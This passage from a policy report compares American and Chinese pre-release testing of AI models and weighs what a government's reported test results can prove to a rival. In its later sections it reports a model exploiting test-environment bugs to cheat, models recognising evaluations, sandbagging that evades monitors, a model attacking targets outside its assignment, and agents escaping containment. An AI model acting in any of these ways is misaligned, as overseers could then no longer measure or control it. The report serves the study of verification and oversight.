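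### The American testing agreements

The older American arrangement is based on agreements between AI developers and a small office in the Commerce Department. The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies.

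Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and agreed to give the office access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The centre said then that it had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not list them, so it is unclear how many took place before release, how long they took, or whether any led a company to change a model.

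A test starts when the developer gives the centre's staff access to a nearly finished version of the model, usually over the internet and without handing over the weights. The developer may weaken or remove the safeguards first, because testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. The staff set the tasks, compare the scores with those of older models, and report the results to the developer, which decides how to respond.

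The early results were public. In December 2024, the office and its British counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. The office gave the model 40 hacking exercises, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately weak program and find a hidden piece of text. The model solved 45 percent, and the best older model in the comparison solved 35 percent. The testers also examined o1's abilities in biology and in software and AI development. They cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

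Some tests check a product for flaws rather than dangerous abilities. In 2025 the centre's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. They combined these with a trick that hijacked the agent, and took control of the computer it was using in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The centre is now poorly placed to reassure other countries. Two former officials said in November 2026 that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The full story, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, says the centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August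 members of Congress began asking why. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, though others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up another route for testing that covers only hacking. The order followed Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. Anthropic at first refused to release it to the public and gave it to about 50 organisations in April. The day Trump signed the order, the company announced it would extend access to about 200, according to a law firm's commentary republished on Mondaq.

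*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials. The decision depends on classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and on a threshold that the agencies choose. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

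If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, typically so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The developer and the government choose them together. The order includes rules to protect the developer's secrets while officials have access, but does not specify what the officials must test or whether they will write a report.

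Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, which may be much earlier than its public release. News accounts often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 May. The government could get it as early as 30 January, three months before the public. If the developer has no trusted partners and releases the model to everyone at once, officials get it 30 days ahead at most.

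The May draft would have given them longer, up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The law firm's commentary on Mondaq treats the final figure as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

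The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the classified threshold because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The article proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. A foreign government that wanted to check the standard would face the same obstacle. Chinese officials can read the order, but they can't find out how good at hacking a model must be before it is covered.

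A model's abilities other than hacking do not affect whether it is covered. A model that is very good at designing viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers could fall below the threshold, and its developer would then have no role in this procedure. Government testers would get access to that model only through the centre's separate agreements.

#### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not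 disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News. Senior officials discussed the pre-release tests at a White House meeting on 12 November, and participation was still voluntary, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The framework still appeared to be unpublished in early December. Outsiders therefore know the procedure set out in the June order, but not how the agencies carry it out or how many models have been through it.

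### Can Washington stop a release?

The order gives officials no power to stop a release. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore release a model after skipping the test or doing badly on it. According to the commentary on Mondaq, participation may become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials.

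The order leaves the government's other powers intact, however. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users had found a way past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). The most likely legal basis is export control, which the department administers. So the government can force a model off the market if it is alarmed enough, but in this case it acted after release and in response to a particular flaw. No published rule makes failing a test grounds for blocking a model.

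Since October, companies have also had to tell the government when a model causes a security incident. Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called this a national security obligation after an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The task force named no penalties, according to Axios, as cited in Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. At the November meeting, according to Shorouk, officials advised agencies to limit companies' legal liability for such incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting.

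On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) takes significant steps without instruction and so breaks through its operator's limits. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the systems meant to contain them. Developers should, for example, be able to shut an agent down quickly, and should watch for attempts to copy the model's weights. This matters for pre-release testing because a model may first cause damage during the test.

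### The White House accord

The companies made separate promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed on 29 September. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company is to monitor its models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to prevent them from hacking or getting into systems by accident. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an outside auditor is to check the company.

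Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then.

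The accord does not require any company to submit a model to the government. It may even make the government's role less clear, because a company with its own testers and a paid auditor can argue that it has done enough. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, raised this problem in the Associated Press story. The accord would give a foreign government less direct evidence than a national test, because that government would be relying on an American company's account of itself, checked by an auditor the company chose.

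American states can also impose duties on developers. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model, but the state does not test the models itself.

### How Chinese companies file a service

Chinese rules apply to services rather than models. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that regulates and censors the internet, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures require a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service that is offered to the public in mainland China and has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Regulators interpret this phrase broadly enough to cover almost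 any chatbot open to the public.

The company first tests its own service or hires someone to do it. It then sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, along with its user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and bank of test questions. Provincial officials review the documents, test the service themselves by asking it questions, and may ask the company to make changes. When they are satisfied, they pass the file to the CAC in Beijing for a final review. The process commonly takes months. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model follows a shorter procedure and registers with the province.

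The Chinese term for this, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but it works much like licensing because a company may not launch until it has completed the filing. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the authorities had cleared the first group of services. The CAC had recorded 302 services by the end of 2024.

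Regulators see the test results, but the CAC does not publish scores or say which services it turned away. The public list gives only the name of each service that passed, the company behind it, and the number and date of the filing. A foreign reader can therefore learn from the list that a service passed, but not how well it did.

### What the Chinese tests cover

The Chinese passing marks are public, unlike the American threshold for hacking. The standards committee TC260 set them out in February 2024 in a document on basic security requirements for generative AI. A national standard with the same general approach followed in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the state as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct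 such as stealing trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Human reviewers put at least 1,000 of them to the service, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It then draws at least 300 harmless questions on subjects such as Chinese politics, history and religion, and the service may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. This limit prevents a company from passing by making the service refuse all questions on sensitive subjects.

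A chatbot can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. Such pass marks make sense for censorship, where an occasional lapse is embarrassing but tolerable. They would be much too low for weapons, because a single working recipe for a biological weapon would be a disaster. American and British testers of safeguards therefore tend instead to try persistently to find one request that gets through.

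The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help users write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no questions or passing marks for these dangers. Some Chinese laboratories test for them anyway. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published results for Chinese and foreign models in areas including hacking, biology, deception and self-replication. This was research, and companies do not need such results to file a service.

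TC260 covers these dangers more fully in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it first published in 2024 and has revised twice. Version 3.0 acknowledges that a model may defeat a test by deceiving its evaluators or by escaping from the test environment, the closed set of computers in which they run it. But the framework is only guidance and does not oblige developers to check for either problem or report to anyone, so an American official could not infer from it that any Chinese company had done so.

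China may still make some of this compulsory. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. It does not create a test, but agencies could cite it as the basis for one.

### Models that neither system catches

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory may therefore train a frontier model and use it internally indefinitely without filing anything, and a company that sells only to customers abroad does not have to file either. The measures also do not clearly cover publishing model weights, although many leading Chinese models are open-weight. A developer that publishes weights online has arguably not provided a service, even if it needs a filing for the chatbot built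 on them.

The American system has similar gaps, though for different legal reasons. A developer can stay out of both the agreements and the June framework, and the 30-day period before release can't apply to a model that is never released. A developer may volunteer an internal model for testing, but the order doesn't require it. Neither country's pre-release system requires the armed forces or intelligence agencies to submit the models they use, which are the ones a rival would worry about most.

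### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release. Its tests cover biology and chemistry, hacking, models' ability to act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. By the end of 2025, it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The institute publishes some results and tells developers about others, but it cannot block a release.

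The EU's AI Act requires developers to do most of the testing themselves. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Developers don't need approval before selling a model, but the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

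### Where American and Chinese testing overlap

If the two governments exchange testing practices, as Bessent expects, they will have few directly comparable tests to discuss. Refusals are the clearest common subject, since the CAC and the American centre both test whether a model will refuse a harmful request. But they define harm differently, and one side accepts a percentage of refusals while the other looks for a single failure. On hacking and weapons, the United States has government tests, while China has mostly guidance and laboratory research.

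Containing models during a test may be the easiest subject to start with. Version 3.0 of the Chinese framework identifies the problem, and the American practices of October include advice on it. Both documents are public, and engineers could compare ways of isolating a test computer without revealing any model's scores. The American hacking tests would be much harder to share, because Washington would first have to decide how much of a classified benchmark to show China, the country it most wants to keep from seeing it.

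| | United States | China | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits a model | Developers that choose to | Companies offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Little: one system is voluntary, the other compulsory |
| When | Before release; under the June order, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before public launch | Both test before launch |
| Who tests | CAISI (now CAISSI) under its agreements; the NSA director decides which models the order covers | The company, then provincial and national CAC officials | Officials take part in both |
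| Who sees the result | The government and, at its discretion, the developer | The company and the regulators; the public sees a list of filed services | Neither now routinely publishes results |
| Can a bad result block release? | No, though the government has used other powers after release | Yes | None |
| Political content | Not a subject of the pre-release agreements or the order | A main subject | None |
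| Refusal of harmful requests | Testers search for ways round safeguards | At least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions | Same subject, different standard |
| Hacking ability | Government tests, including a classified benchmark | Guidance and laboratory research | Partial |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Government tests under the agreements | Guidance and laboratory research | Partial |
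| Deceiving testers or escaping a test | Voluntary practices on control incidents | Framework 3.0, non-binding | Containment, in guidance only |

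## What can one government's test results prove to another?

A government that reports "we tested the model and it passed" is asking a rival to accept five things. Its testers ran the test. They ran it on the model that the company later released. They tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. They compared the result with a limit that both sides know. And the government is telling the truth about the outcome. If any of these is false, the report is worth little. (To pass, here, means to stay below the agreed limit, so a model passes a test of hacking ability by scoring low.)

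Suppose a rival gives each of the five claims a 90 percent chance of being true. If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. In practice they are correlated, since a government that would invent a test would also invent its result. If the rival's only reason to doubt any of the claims is that the government might be dishonest, the chance that all five are true could be as high as 90 percent. That chance can never exceed the chance that the least credible claim is true.

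### What could support each claim

The natural evidence that a test took place is its records, including the dates, the testers' names, the computing bill and logs of the questions and answers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests hard-to-falsify audit trails, and legal protection for whistleblowers so that employees can vouch for what their employers claim. A good audit trail stops a laboratory from rewriting its records later, but a government that controls the laboratory can have it write false ones from the start. Whistleblowers are more useful in a country where they can talk to journalists, as former officials did about the American testing centre in November.

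Showing that the testers examined the model that was released is also hard, because developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable public model, describes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems. Apollo had three days to examine a "near-final, representative version". The changes made after such a test may be trivial, but a foreign reader has only the company's word for that. The product that customers use also includes instructions, tools and filters, which the company can change at any time without changing the weights.

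To show that the elicitation was good enough, a report can state how many attempts the testers made, which tools and how much computing time the model had, and whether the company removed the safeguards before testing. The other government's specialists could judge from this whether the effort was serious, but not whether a different approach would have produced a higher score. The most convincing evidence comes after release, if outsiders who are strongly motivated to get a higher score fail to do so.

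To share a limit, both governments need to know the tasks, the marking rules and the score that counts as too high. Neither currently has this information from the other for dangerous abilities. The American threshold for hacking is classified, and China's published passing marks mostly concern forbidden content. Without a shared limit, "passed" means only that the model met a standard chosen by the government that tested it.

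No document from a government can prove that the government is honest. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect a state checking another's compliance to learn only the broad outlines of the other's computing by its own means. They also list the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements, and a pass is a claim that the model lacks some ability. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, a rival has to judge honesty from evidence outside the report, such as the government's past record, intelligence, leaks, and how much the government would lose if caught lying.

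### What a hash of the weights shows

Cryptography can help show whether the testers had the right model. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common standard, the string has 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same string, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a model's weights from their hash.

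Testers could compute a hash of the weights on the day of the test, and their government could send it to the rival that same day. The rival would learn nothing useful about the model from the hash. If the company later published the weights, the rival could download them, compute their hash and compare it with the one it had received. A match would prove that the testers' government already had this exact file, or its hash, when it sent the message. It would not prove that anyone had tested the file or what the test found.

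The hash proves much less if the model's weights stay secret. The rival can only send the model questions over the internet, and it can't tell from the answers which file produced them. The company can declare that its servers run the tested weights, but the rival can't verify this without a trusted check on the hardware.

A mismatch between hashes is also hard to interpret. Companies often store a model's weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run, which changes almost every number in the file but may barely affect the model's behavior. A company may also have trained the model further and given it new abilities. The hash changes in both cases, and comparing hashes doesn't show how much the model has changed. An agreement that used hashes would therefore need one for every released version and a rule about which changes require a new test.

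Hashes also cannot show that a list of models is complete. If a government sends hashes for twelve tested models and leaves out a thirteenth model, the other government cannot detect the omission from the hashes.

### Why testers keep their questions secret

If a test's questions and answers are on the internet, a model may learn them during training, and its score then reflects memory as well as ability. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic revised the scores of its Claude Opus 4.6 model on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. In one set-up, a better detection method flagged 11 such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight, so the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anthropic could make this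 small correction only because it had the full record of what the model did.

The other reason to keep tests secret is security. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests of chemical, biological and nuclear abilities involve sensitive information, which could leak to the other party. A well-chosen question about making a weapon shows which steps experts consider difficult. Even the threshold for a hacking test suggests how good at hacking a model must be before the government's own defenders start to worry.

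But secrecy prevents the rival from checking whether the tasks were hard, whether the testers marked them correctly, or whether the government quietly raised the limit after a favourite company exceeded it. Honest testers also make mistakes. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a test of medical advice because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. The Federation of American Scientists warned that few people could notice such a mistake in a classified test.

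A partial compromise is to disclose everything except the questions. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" as a best practice. A government might explain how it runs and marks its tests, and send its rival a hash of the question file before testing begins. Years later, when the questions are out of date, it could release them, and the rival could use the hash to confirm that they were the original ones and judge how hard they were. This would work for some hacking tasks, since software flaws lose their value once somebody fixes them, but not for questions about pathogens, which stay dangerous.

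### How much a reported pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate in the light of new evidence, shows how much a report should reassure a rival. Take again a rival that sees a 20 percent chance of a violation, but now allow for imperfect tests. A compliant state would report a pass 98 percent of the time, with a false alarm in the remaining 2 percent. A violator would report a pass 90 percent of the time, because its test missed the problem or because it lied. After a reported pass, the chance of a violation is

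(0.2 × 0.90) / (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.18 / 0.964 ≈ 18.7 percent.

The report has moved the estimate by only about one percentage point. If the rival instead runs a test itself, and a violator's model passes it only 40 percent of the time, the 0.18 in the calculation becomes 0.08, and the chance of a violation after a pass falls to 9.3 percent.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any government. Varying them shows that how much a pass adds depends mainly on how often a violator would get one. If a compliant state never had a false alarm, the first result would fall only from 18.7 to 18.4 percent. The starting estimate affects the final number a great deal. A rival that began at 10 percent would also end at 9.3 percent after the weak report, but almost all of that reassurance would come from what the rival already believed.

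A violating government reports a failure only if its test catches the violation and it then admits the result. The 90 percent in the first example might come from a test that catches half of all violations and a government that would admit a fifth of those caught. The table varies these two rates and keeps everything else the same.

| Who tests | Test catches a violation | Government admits it | Violator gets a pass | Chance of a violation after a pass |
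|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own government | 50% | 20% | 90% | 18.7% |
| Own government, better test | 90% | 20% | 82% | 17.3% |
| Own government, more honest | 50% | 80% | 60% | 13.3% |
| Own government, both improvements | 90% | 80% | 28% | 6.7% |
| The rival | 60% | Not needed | 40% | 9.3% |

If a government would probably lie about its test results, a much better test helps a rival government very little. A mediocre test that the rival runs itself helps more, because the rival doesn't have to rely on anyone else to admit the result. How much such tests can achieve in practice depends on which models the rival can access. Test quality matters more if the rival is worried only about honest mistakes.

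Ten passes from one source may be little better evidence than one. They would lower the estimate in the first example to 9.6 percent if their errors were independent, but a government that lied about its first model would probably lie about the next nine, and a test that can't detect a particular problem will miss it every time.

### One set of runs, three results

Even honest professional testers often don't know how good their tests are, although the discussion so far has treated test quality as a known number.

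METR, an American non-profit organisation, measures AI models by their "50 percent time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and access to the model's raw reasoning, which is more than most outside testers get.

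METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the tasks did not allow. When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the time horizon was more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

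Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

If an agreement set a limit of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under either of the others, on the same runs and without anyone lying. A rival government told only that the model had passed would not know that the result depended on the marking rule. It isn't obvious which rule is right, because a model that gets round a test's restrictions hasn't done the task but has shown a skill that would worry anyone responsible for a computer network.

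METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of others and would not enable fully automated AI research. This was a reasonable expert judgment, but to accept it, a foreign government would have to trust both METR's reading of the trend and the scores OpenAI supplied. It would also have to accept that METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

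### The same model with different software

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model each task, carries out the actions the model chooses, and controls how much the model can remember from one step to the next. The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on the same games.

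With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It carries the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
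|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One model can therefore score anywhere from 17.5 to 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run, so a large testing budget is poor evidence of good elicitation.

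Both scores are correct. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's tools. Parties to an agreement limiting dangerous abilities would have reason to prefer the second measurement, because a serious attacker would use the best tools available. The first would be fairer for comparing an American model with a Chinese one. The parties would have to choose one and update it as better tools appeared.

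Developers have an advantage over any other tester because they know their model well enough to suspect that a low score is misleading. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how, in July, before Astra came out, staff were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and traced them to the harness. The staff also wanted a higher score. If a high score had meant that OpenAI couldn't sell the model, they would have had much less reason to look.

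A correct score can also mislead when it is reported without its test conditions. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its score of 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained that GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. A diplomatic note that gave only a percentage could mislead its readers in the same way.

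Puzzle games are very different from weapons tasks, and remembering earlier steps helps in these games. The harness may make less difference to a test of short chemistry questions, but it is likely to matter more for hacking, where a model may have to work for hours and keep track of what it has tried.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers can choose a better harness or marking rule, but they have less control over evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 of them from tests. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest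 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

Because the researchers asked the model directly, this is close to an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions and example conversations could shift the results by more than the real differences between models.

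Other researchers read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and count how often it mentions a test. This count is a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, since it may do so without writing it down. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at extra-high reasoning effort and 50.6 percent at maximum effort, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but according to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model either way, because it recognised the tests so often and time was short.

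The rates depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI used simulated tools to replay more than 54,000 real programming tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a different kind of experiment, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Realistic tests seem to help, though the trend at OpenAI suggests each new model will need more realistic ones.

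Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and researchers disagree about how often it does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal sense of being tested, which changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue any assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

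A study that two OpenAI researchers published in November 2026 found that six models all respected warnings less often in a safety test than in roughly similar cases of real use. This is the reverse of the natural worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones. Their success seemed to depend on what they guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

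The evidence is inconclusive because it covers only six models and the comparison is approximate. But if a model's awareness of being tested can either raise or lower its safety scores, a rival government can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from the other side's results.

If an agreement limits dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do badly on the tests for them, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes it as possible that a model could choose to do this or that people could instruct it to, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to underperform, it could sometimes do so without the company's monitors detecting it. There is no evidence that any government has used sandbagging to fake a pass, but a suspicious rival would have to allow for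 it, and it would undermine even a test with complete and genuine records.

OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for failures, and considers the combination better evidence than any one method, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) ("OpenAI discovered a blind spot in AI safety"). A government that tests a model for a few weeks before release can use fixed tests and AI agents. It would have to rely on the company for evidence from real use, which before release means use inside the company.

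### When a government reports a failure

Much of this scepticism does not apply to reported failures. A reported failure is credible even from a source that the rival distrusts, because a government or company that wanted to deceive would report a pass. In the first example above, a violator reports a failure 10 percent of the time and a compliant state 2 percent. A reported failure raises the chance of a violation from 20 percent to about 56 percent, while a reported pass lowers it by only about one point. A failure in the rival's own test would raise it to about 88 percent.

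The Astra card contains several results of this kind. OpenAI declared that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which its rules demand safeguards even for use inside the company. It also published unflattering results from Britain's AI Security Institute. In a simulated hacking exercise, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet. When the instructions forbade this more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not say how much the model's suspicion that the exercise was a simulation had affected its behaviour. A reader can doubt the exact rates and still accept that British testers saw the behaviour and that OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent it.

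However, it is not always clear whether a admission goes against the interests of whoever makes it. Saying that a model is exceptionally good at hacking is awkward for a company that wants to sell it widely, but it also advertises the model, and a government might want its rivals to fear its models. The British findings are harder to explain that way, since few customers want a program that attacks strangers' computers.

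A reported failure also concerns only one model. A government could admit to minor failures to make its passes on more important models look honest. Doing this for years would be expensive if each admission delayed a product, so a long record of such admissions deserves some weight. In the table above, if a rival came to believe that the other government would admit 80 percent of the violations it found instead of 20 percent, the rival's estimate of the chance of a violation after a pass would fall from 18.7 to 13.3 percent.

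METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open cheating and from OpenAI's willingness to report internal incidents, because both suggested that OpenAI would also notice and disclose something worse. METR said that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional pre-release test could not show whether they had. A rival government would have the same difficulty with a long series of reported passes, because a state with safe models, a state with weak tests and a state that lied would all report one.

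If the rival imposes sanctions for every reported failure, the testing government has a strong reason to report only passes. The parties could instead agree that a state complies if it reports a dangerous model and keeps it off the market until the company has fixed it, and violates the agreement if it conceals or releases such a model. The rival would still need a way to detect failures that the testing government didn't report.

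## What can a government learn by testing the other side's released models?

A government can test the other side's models after release to look for unreported failures. It does not need the developer's consent, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and any customer the provider accepts can send questions to a closed one. American and British testers have examined several Chinese models since 2025, and their results do not depend on statements from Chinese officials.

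These tests resemble national technical means, such as satellites, because the government uses its own instruments from outside the other country. But a satellite can photograph a missile base that the other side would rather hide, while a tester sees only the models that a company has chosen to release. Even if the tests are very thorough, the company may have more capable models that it hasn't released.

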